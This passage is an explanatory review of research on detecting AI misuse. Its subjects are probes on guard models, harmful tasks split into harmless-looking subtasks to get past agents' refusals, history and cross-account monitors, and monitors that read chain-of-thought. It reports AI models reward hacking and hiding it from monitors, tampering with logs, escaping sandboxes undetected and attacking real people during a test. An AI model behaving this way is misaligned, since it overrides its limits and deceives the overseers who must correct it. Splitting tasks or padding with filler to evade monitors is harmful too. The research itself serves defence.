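These probes read the guard's hidden states, not those of the model that wrote the answer, and this matters for the critics' argument. The guard runs on a finished answer, so the probes don't read anything from earlier in generation. The result shows that a guard can compute information about harm that its own verdict doesn't use, and that an operator can recover some of it while still checking only the finished answer.

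### What moving inward changes

Classifiers on hidden states mostly still have the problem of reacting to wording rather than meaning. Probes trained on prompts whose form gives away the label learn the form, much as some guard models learned to treat any refusal as safe. Probes often remain useful where word counts fail, so hidden states can help, but the advantage varies with the test set, and operators have to reset the thresholds for each new kind of traffic. Larger and more careful training reduces the problem but doesn't end it, since Google's production probe still missed many attacks rewritten as stories. People can also optimise a model or its inputs so that a probe misses harmful content, and *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports that optimised text removed the benefit of its own probe.

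The same paper tested probes and guard models on a task that cannot be solved from vocabulary or topic alone. Each item combines a rule with a scenario. One rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days, and another to keep it for at least 90 days. Keeping data for 120 days breaks the first rule and satisfies the second, while deleting it after 30 days does the opposite. A detector that reads only the rule or only the scenario therefore performs at chance.

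Existing probes had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54, and a guard model designed to follow a supplied policy had 0.535. Retraining a probe on this task raised its AUROC to 0.67 at best. A language model that had to give its verdict in a single token scored 0.507, but the same model scored 0.849 on a sample of the items when it could reason step by step first. On this task, step-by-step reasoning helped far more than access to hidden states.

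## Benchmarks of harm spread over harmless-looking steps

In some misuse, no single output is harmful. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. They asked language models for cover letters and answers to interview questions. A cover letter reads the same whether or not the applicant exists, so even a better output filter could not detect the misuse from the letter. A probe could not detect it either, because the model's hidden states come from the same harmless request.

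Brown and colleagues also plotted hidden states from Llama-3-8B on a two-dimensional map. Jailbreak prompts lay near questions that leading models refuse, while the pieces of split-up questions mostly lay near questions that those models answer. Splitting a question into more pieces made the pieces look more harmless. The map discards most of the information in the hidden states, so a trained probe might separate the pieces from the answered questions better than the map suggests.

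The harm in such cases is settled by the user's purpose, before the first request. Checking the model's computations sooner therefore brings a monitor no closer to the point where the harm is settled, but reading more of the sequence of steps might. Glukhov and colleagues already showed, with an argument about composition, that a filter that judges pieces separately can't rule this misuse out. Benchmarks measure how often the misuse succeeds and how much a record of earlier steps helps.

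### Three requests about a hotel

Suppose that, within a week, someone asks a chatbot what guests tend to praise about lakeside hotels, then for a cheerful first-person account of a weekend at one, and then for the same account retold by a retired teacher and by a young father. Each request is harmless on its own, but together they suggest that the person is writing fake reviews, though a novelist might ask for the same things.

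If one user in 1,000 is writing fake reviews, and each of the three requests is five times as common among those users as among everyone else, a filter that reads one request can raise its estimate from 0.1% to about 0.5%. A history monitor that reads all three can multiply the odds by five three times, from 1:999 to 125:999, or about 11%. That might justify a closer look, but eight in nine of the users it flagged would be innocent. The 11% is probably too high, because innocent users also make these requests together. A novelist who has made the first is more likely to make the other two.

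If an AI agent is doing the whole job, its written plan may state that the accounts are to be posted as guest reviews, and a monitor that reads the plan could detect the harm with near certainty. The monitor has no plan to read if the user keeps it private and sends only the three requests.

### Agents on whole and split tasks

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested agents on this kind of misuse with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks involving databases, code repositories, messaging and file storage. Nearly half the tasks concern financial crime or tampering with audit records. Each task is written both as a single request and as a sequence of three to nine subtasks, six on average.

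As a check that the subtasks were harmless by themselves, three guard models classified each one without the rest of its task. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of them harmless, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%. On a random sample of 150 subtasks, human judgments agreed with the guard models' labels between 94.7% and 98.7% of the time.

The 3% flag rate is per subtask. With about 46 flags among roughly 1,500 subtasks, a guard that stopped a task at its first flag could have stopped up to 46 tasks, or 18% of all tasks. The guards read instructions rather than the agents' outputs, so this was a test of prompt filtering.

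Kothamasu and colleagues then ran seven agents on both versions. Six of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, behaved alike, while Qwen3-Coder-30B refused much less from the start:

| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Fully completed, six agents | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

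A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any one of its subtasks, so the refusal rate per subtask was lower still.

Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation after every subtask, as if each had come from a new account, so an agent's only link to the earlier steps was whatever those steps had changed in its files and databases. The results show how agents behave without a memory of the sequence. They don't quite show, as the paper concludes, that current safeguards fail to reason about intent that builds up over several subtasks, because an agent with the whole history might have refused more often.

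When agents failed to finish a split task, it was usually because they made a mistake in carrying it out. Safety refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of the failures, depending on the agent. More reliable agents could therefore complete more of these tasks with no change in their safeguards. A weak model without safety training neither refused nor completed any of the whole tasks, which suggests that the stronger agents' success depended on their skill.

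All 253 tasks are harmful, so DecompBench can't show how often a monitor that reads whole sequences would interrupt an honest project.

### Keeping the most suspicious requests

The history monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2025 stores up to 30 requests per user, keeping those that a guard model scored as most harmful. Whenever the user sends another request, a language model reads the stored ones together and judges whether the user is misusing the system.

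The harmful requests in the test came from biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models refuse, and the harmless ones came from questions on similar subjects that the models answer, which made the two hard to tell apart. Llama Guard 3, reading one request at a time, had an AUROC of 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

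With the stored requests, the retrained Llama Guard's AUROC on split questions rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, while that of Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Stored requests apparently help little if the model can't connect them. Storing a few requests and making one more model call each time added little overhead.

The obvious way to weaken such a monitor is to add unrelated filler requests. A simpler design that read only a user's latest requests failed because filler pushed the harmful requests out of its window. The 30-request store keeps harmful requests regardless of age, but heavy filler still considerably increased false alarms for every classifier tested.

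This design may also be harder on long-standing users, because someone who has sent 400 harmless requests is judged only on the 30 that look worst, while someone who has sent 20 is judged on all of them.

### How soon history monitors raise an alarm

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also measures when a monitor raises an alarm. It defines direct harm as a single message that achieves a harmful aim by itself. A message is contextually harmful if the probability of a harmful aim is near zero given that message alone, *P*(*h* | *mₜ*) ≈ 0, but approaches 1 given the earlier conversation too.

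The benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic conversations in two tracks. The decomposition track contains 582 harmful tasks that a user has split up, 583 harmless multi-step tasks, versions of the harmful tasks with unrelated requests mixed in, and versions in which the agent refuses partway. In the prompt-injection track, the harmful instruction reaches the agent inside a tool's result, such as an email. An alarm is on time if it falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that achieves the overall aim. The median window is ten messages long for split tasks and two for injections.

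The table gives results with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor. The shares caught and caught on time are the highest each monitor could reach while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor judges | AUROC, split tasks | Caught | Caught on time | AUROC, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message, read alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 |
| Purpose of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 |
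| Agent's latest action, given the history | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 |
| Suspicious quotations extracted from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 |

The on-time figures are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same conversations they used for testing. Fixing the thresholds beforehand lowered the figures by about 12 points on average.

A monitor that read one message at a time caught 78% of split tasks, and adding the conversation history raised this to about 95%. The single-message monitor could hardly have caught so many if every step had looked harmless. In about 60% of the labelled harmful conversations, the agent did something plainly harmful, such as entering an account without permission, before it reached the final aim. The benchmark therefore mixes harm that no single output contains with harm that a good single-step filter should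 catch.

The way the conversations were made may also have helped that monitor. The model that wrote the agent's replies knew the harmful aim and could have revealed it in them. Pramod and colleagues checked for this by regenerating 50 conversations without telling the model the aim, and the monitor that judges overall purpose caught 40 of them, down from 42. However, user messages triggered 34 of those 40 alarms, and those messages were identical in both versions. The check therefore provides little evidence about a monitor that reads only the agent's side.

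Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early. Of the 21 early alarms that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email that had not been sent. Two concerned steps that were already harmful, and one had no good basis. The researchers count those 18 as errors because stopping an agent before it has done anything harmful can be needlessly disruptive, though an operator trying to prevent fraud might welcome them.

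The conversations that end in a refusal support their caution. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still raised an alarm in 28% to 48% of cases for most of the models tested. The monitor that judged overall purpose did so in 82% to 99% of cases for all but one model, and usually rated the refusal itself at least 8 out of 10 for malice. Some guard models make the opposite mistake and treat harmful text as safe because it contains a refusal phrase.

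Light filler, with harmless requests in about half the gaps between harmful ones, lowered the share caught by only one to five percentage points.

Pramod and colleagues also tested the instructions from a lightweight monitor that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025. The monitor estimates the probability of a harmful aim from the user's requests so far and stops the conversation when the estimate crosses a threshold. Chen and colleagues had found that a small model with well-chosen instructions beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. In the new test, nine versions of those instructions had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.96 on split tasks with Gemma 4. The four versions that included worked examples gave so many harmless conversations the highest possible score that no threshold kept false alarms within 10%. All nine versions were close to chance on injections.

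Small models also did well on split tasks. A Qwen model with 2 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 when it judged overall purpose. Having the monitor reason step by step before scoring rarely helped enough to justify the extra computation. Qwen3.6 27B wrote 38 to 113 times as much text and had a slightly lower AUROC, while Gemma 4's AUROC rose by at most 0.036. Rereading also adds a lot of computation, since a monitor that rereads everything at each step of a 70-message conversation processes 2,485 messages in total, instead of 70.

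### Requests spread over accounts

A monitor that follows one account is little help when an attack's requests come from many accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent against about thirty targets, through small tasks that looked like ordinary defensive work. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic identified the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

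Their own monitor tries to make such connections while the requests are still arriving. An ordinary monitor first scores each request. The system then converts the conversation into a list of numbers, which is similar for similar texts, and uses it to add the conversation to the closest group of earlier conversations from any account. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads its most suspicious conversations and decides whether they belong to one campaign. Because the system compares each request with a summary of each group rather than with every stored conversation, about 99% of requests had almost no added delay.

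With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of simulated cyberattack campaigns and wrongly refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor alone caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor alone caught 55%, at a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, or about 400 wrongful refusals in 27,200 harmless conversations. Real services probably have a far larger share of harmless traffic, and Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage shrank as that share grew.

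At a more sensitive setting, the monitor also cut the number of harmful steps taken before detection from 37.2 to 25.4. It caught misuse earlier in a campaign, rather than earlier in the generation of an answer, by comparing each request with older conversations, many of which had already finished.

Six people with full access to the monitor spent two months trying to defeat it. The weaknesses they found led to design changes, but Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker can still hide evidence. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because people reuse variants of the same prompt across accounts.

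A language model may catch attacks spread over several sessions better when it reads selected parts of the record instead of all of it. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested both approaches. When a model read every message in order, the share of attacks it caught fell by about half if no single session gave the attack away. The share fell less when a model read only the 50 most informative fragments. The result is preliminary because each of the two test sets had only 54 scenarios and every model tested was a Claude model.

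### False alarms, privacy and other systems

Long, legitimate projects are the main source of difficulty because they also consist of related steps towards one aim. Azarafrooz reports false alarms on harmless records that resemble attacks separately from those on plainly harmless records, and an operator would most need the figure for records that resemble attacks. The 10% false alarm rate allowed in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark is generous, because where misuse is rare, nearly all the alarms would fall on legitimate projects. At a 2% allowance, five of the six main combinations of monitor and track had no usable threshold with Gemma 4.

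A stored history also reduces users' privacy, including that of users who never trigger an alarm. Someone's most suspicious requests will often include questions about crime, weapons or illness that the person would least like others to read. The monitor that works across accounts intrudes further by examining different people's conversations together. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Deleting histories sooner would reduce the intrusion, but it would also let slow sequences go undetected.

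In their 2025 design, Brown and colleagues assume that a company can trace all of a person's requests to one account. They argue that switching accounts costs money and may look unusual, and they suggest that companies consider stricter identity or payment checks. Those checks would apply to honest users too. Kothamasu and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could use different companies' models for different subtasks. The checks wouldn't help in that case, because each company's monitor would have only part of the sequence.

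## Monitors that read a model's reasoning and plans

An AI agent might delete a log file to free disk space or to hide a mistake. A monitor that reads only the action can't tell which, but the agent may have written down its reason first. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that monitoring now typically uses one language model to read another's reasoning text as well as its actions. How much this helps depends on whether models write down the reasoning that matters for their actions.

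### Why reasoning text can hold more than the output

Developers usually score a reasoning model on its final answer rather than its reasoning text, so training puts less pressure on the model to make that text look harmless. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that the reasoning can therefore contain things that training has removed from the outputs, such as an intention to cheat. Some models wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task.

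The design of the models is another reason. Most language models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A model with 100 layers, for example, can carry out a chain of at most about 100 dependent steps before it has to write a token. Writing the token sends the result back to the bottom layer, where the chain can continue, so a long enough chain has to pass through the text.

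A model's written reasoning may leave out the incriminating part. On easier tasks, the model could manage without written reasoning, so a monitor relies on the model's tendency to write its thoughts down anyway.

In October 2025, reasoning text on hard tasks was easy to follow. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade the reasoning behind correct answers from five models. Average scores were at least 97% for legibility and at least 95% for coverage (how many of the necessary steps the text contained). The tests gave the models no incentive to hide anything, and the grades don't show whether the text reflected the models' actual computation.

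### Monitors with and without the reasoning

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI monitored coding agents for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Monitoring the agents' reasoning worked better than monitoring only their actions, according to the summary in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026).

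In December 2025, Guan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, published a broader set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Some tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a detail added to the prompt had changed the answer. Others tested whether the reasoning contained the necessary steps, or whether the monitor could recognise reward hacking. The overall score is the share of cases caught multiplied by the share of clean cases correctly passed. A monitor that catches 85% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones scores 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.77, which is within the paper's reported range of 0.7 to 0.8.

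Reading a model's reasoning helps monitors more with some models than with others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether monitors could catch agents secretly completing a side task in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the share caught by more than 50 percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning raised it much less. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may explain part of the difference. Monitors also caught Claude very often from its actions alone, which left less room for improvement.

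When the monitor couldn't read an agent's reasoning, the agent's chance of success seemed to depend on how capable it was compared with the monitor. So access to the reasoning may matter most when the agent is more capable than the monitor.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind now publish results for monitors that read only the actions, only the reasoning, or both. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) found that the companies' tasks and measures differ too much for direct comparison. They also report OpenAI's account of a 2026 hacking incident involving its agents and the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor wasn't running at the time.

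### Hints that the answers left out

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured how often a model's reasoning mentions an influence that its answer omits. Twelve open models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, each with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In the 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option the hint suggested, Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

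| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A monitor that read only the answers would have found the hint in 33% of these cases, while one that also read the reasoning would have found it in 88%. The gap varied widely between models. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 19.6% of cases, compared with 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Models often mentioned a professor's opinion in their answers, but they were more likely to leave out a leaked answer key.

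These influences were misleading hints, not harmful plans, so the 55.4% isn't an estimate of how much harm an output filter misses. A multiple-choice answer can be complete without mentioning a hint, but an answer that explains how to make a poison has to contain the instructions. The result applies better when the harm lies in an output's purpose, which the output doesn't have to state.

The keyword search also makes the figures approximate. The keywords included "pattern", "sequence", "source" and "consistent", which often appear in ordinary scientific reasoning. Accidental matches are more likely in the reasoning texts, which run to thousands of tokens, than in the answers, and this would inflate the 55.4%. The search also misses paraphrases, and Young considers the net effect uncertain. Some models would probably have chosen the same wrong option without the hint, which may account for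 part of the 11.8%.

### Influences that never reach the text

Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested whether monitors can still detect an influence on a model's behaviour when nobody has told the model to hide it. They gave seven reasoning models a task and added an irrelevant detail that tended to change the result. For example, a user booking a flight might mention that people have criticised one airline's labour practices. In a matching version, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the reasoning in the cases where the model's behaviour had changed.

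| Task | Told to act on the detail and conceal it | Detail mentioned in passing | Mentioned in passing, with a prompt to focus on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, job applicants and so on | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for the seventh | Not tested |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

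For the multiple-choice questions, the detail was that the correct answers in the worked examples were all in the same position. Detection on these questions and on the everyday choices was 41 to 46 points lower when the researchers did not tell the model to conceal anything. This is probably because a model told to conceal something reasons about it, and often repeats it in that reasoning.

The last column matters for companies because a developer might well tell a model to ignore irrelevant details, hoping to make it fairer. In the everyday choices, the prompt hardly reduced how often the detail changed the model's choice, but it cut detection to 5% because it removed most of the evidence of the bias.

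The researchers made the monitor's task easier by telling it which detail to look for. On the software task, it caught 93% of cases and scored 0.81 on the measure that Guan and colleagues used. If both figures cover the same cases, they imply a false-positive rate of about 13%, which appears moderate. On the everyday choices, it scored only 0.16 on the same measure, far below the 0.7 to 0.8 in the OpenAI tests.

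Duzan and Cooper Stickland also made the detail harder to use. They replaced a single fact about an airline with a chain of facts about parent companies and contractors that the model had to connect. Detection in the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%, as would be expected if models have to write out long chains of reasoning. Most models had to reason in writing once the chain reached 6 links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't have to until it reached 15. More capable models may therefore write down less of their reasoning.

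The experiment didn't include a monitor that read only the output, so it doesn't show that reading the reasoning is worse than reading the output alone. Even a 16% detection rate may be an improvement over reading only the output, because a monitor can't tell from an airline's name why the model chose it. Detection fell in all four tasks when the researchers added stronger pressure to conceal the influence, so these monitors can also be evaded.

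### Text written after the decision

A model can also settle on an answer first and write the reasoning afterwards. According to Young, Boppana and colleagues (2026) used probes on hidden states and found that models often commit to an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it. Young also cites Ye and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning loses much of its influence on the answer only after 70–85% of its length. A probe that predicts the answer early shows only that the answer can be read from the hidden states early, and Ye and colleagues' result suggests that the reasoning often keeps affecting the answer for much longer.

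Reasoning that an agent writes after making a decision can still be useful to a monitor. If the agent has decided to delete a file and then writes that it will, the monitor can stop the deletion. The agent's stated reason is less trustworthy than the stated plan, because the agent may have made it up to fit the decision.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of hacking skills in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the model's explanation would have treated the attack as part of an exercise.

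Monitors may be poor at spotting bad justifications when the conclusion looks acceptable. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight language models check 237 written solutions to hard physics problems for errors. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed) was 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Giving the models the correct answer raised it to 0.80, and much of that gain came from catching more solutions with wrong answers. There was no evidence that it helped them with the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

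The researchers then told the monitors that the wrong answer in each faulty solution was correct, without changing the solution. The share of these solutions that the monitors flagged fell by 66 percentage points. The test used physics errors rather than harmful plans, and the sample of 24 was small. Still, a monitor that reads both reasoning and output might make the same mistake with harm, and trust a suspicious plan because the output looks harmless.

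### Penalising bad reasoning

Penalising a model in training for bad reasoning that a monitor recognises can teach the model to hide its intentions. When Baker and colleagues tried this, the models' reasoning looked harmless, but the reward hacking continued.

For example, suppose a coding agent earns 1 point when its tests pass. Honest work succeeds 40% of the time and cheating always succeeds, but the developer deducts 1 point if the monitor finds cheating in the reasoning. Honest work then earns 0.4 points on average, and cheating openly earns 0. Cheating without mentioning it in the reasoning earns 1, so training favours it. If the monitor could also detect cheating from the agent's actions, silent cheating would earn 0 too.

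Less direct pressure might have a similar effect. Korbak and colleagues note that the same weights produce a model's reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to look good could also change the reasoning. Showing reasoning to users might give companies a motive to make it look safe. But Korbak and colleagues don't rule out all training on reasoning, since some forms might improve safety enough to justify a small loss in what monitors can see.

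### The state of monitoring in late 2026

In December 2026, AISI reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind that statement, adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

One of these properties is the need to reason in writing. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately estimates 15 to 40 minutes on a wider range of tasks. Forecasts based on data up to April 2026 had predicted that models would reach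 30 minutes at the end of the decade.

AISI also had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. A monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off and excluded the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of its total runs. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

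This result concerns monitors that read only actions, so it doesn't show that monitors of reasoning have failed. But monitoring actions is the obvious fallback when reasoning text becomes less informative, and the test suggests that this fallback is getting weaker too.

The companies' system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release, also report a decline in monitorability. The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The Stack reports that monitors with full access did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman write that Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less in the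 more powerful models.

Ordinary progress in AI seems to make models harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more without written reasoning when initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Later training can give models more control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI expects this kind of monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

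Press reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra passes each token through some of its layers repeatedly, though OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed this. A 100-layer model that ran all its layers three times per token could carry out about 300 dependent steps, instead of 100, before writing anything.

Monitoring a model's reasoning still has some clear successes. When OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal systems, their reasoning remained transparent. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said that monitoring of reasoning "has no good substitute now". The GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, however, treats the model's own alignment as the main protection when many people use a model, and monitoring as an additional layer.

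### Translating hidden states into text

If models write down less of their reasoning, a monitor could try to read it from their hidden states. One way to translate hidden states into text is to train a second language model to take them as input and describe them or answer questions about them. A translation can include something nobody thought to test for, whereas a probe only tests for what its designer chose in advance.

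Anthropic uses readouts of this kind in its safety tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading internal states reviews each test conversation, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect an internal state to a specific choice the model made. By this measure, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice in 43% of conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

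A fluent description of hidden states may be inaccurate, because the model that writes it could be inferring its content from the topic, much as a probe can rely on vocabulary. A fair test would compare that model with one that reads only the text, on cases where the hidden states contain information that the text doesn't reveal.

Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, said that translating a model's internals into text was tractable, while fully explaining its mechanisms had proved difficult. Anthropic runs monitors in production that are based on such translation tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

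### When a stated plan adds information

Reading a model's reasoning can give a monitor strong evidence of harm, but only weak evidence of safety. Suppose agents delete 1,000 log files, and 10 of the deletions are meant to hide a mistake. All 1,000 actions look identical, so a monitor that reads only the actions would have to stop every deletion to be sure of catching the 10. If the reasoning reveals the real purpose in 6 of those 10 cases and never falsely suggests it in the other 990, a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch those 6 without a false alarm. Of the remaining 994 deletions, 4 are meant to hide a mistake, so harmless-looking reasoning lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.4%.

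Reading a model's reasoning has an advantage over filtering its output when the output doesn't reveal the purpose. If an answer contains working instructions for a weapon, the harm is already in the text, and reading the reasoning mainly gives an earlier warning. If a person hides their purpose and asks for one harmless step at a time, the model's reasoning contains no plan to read. Reading the plan helps most when an agent is itself pursuing the harmful purpose and the task is too long for it to work out without writing down its reasoning.

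In the log file example, a monitor that read the reasoning after the deletion would identify the same 6 cases as one that read it before, but too late to prevent the deletion.
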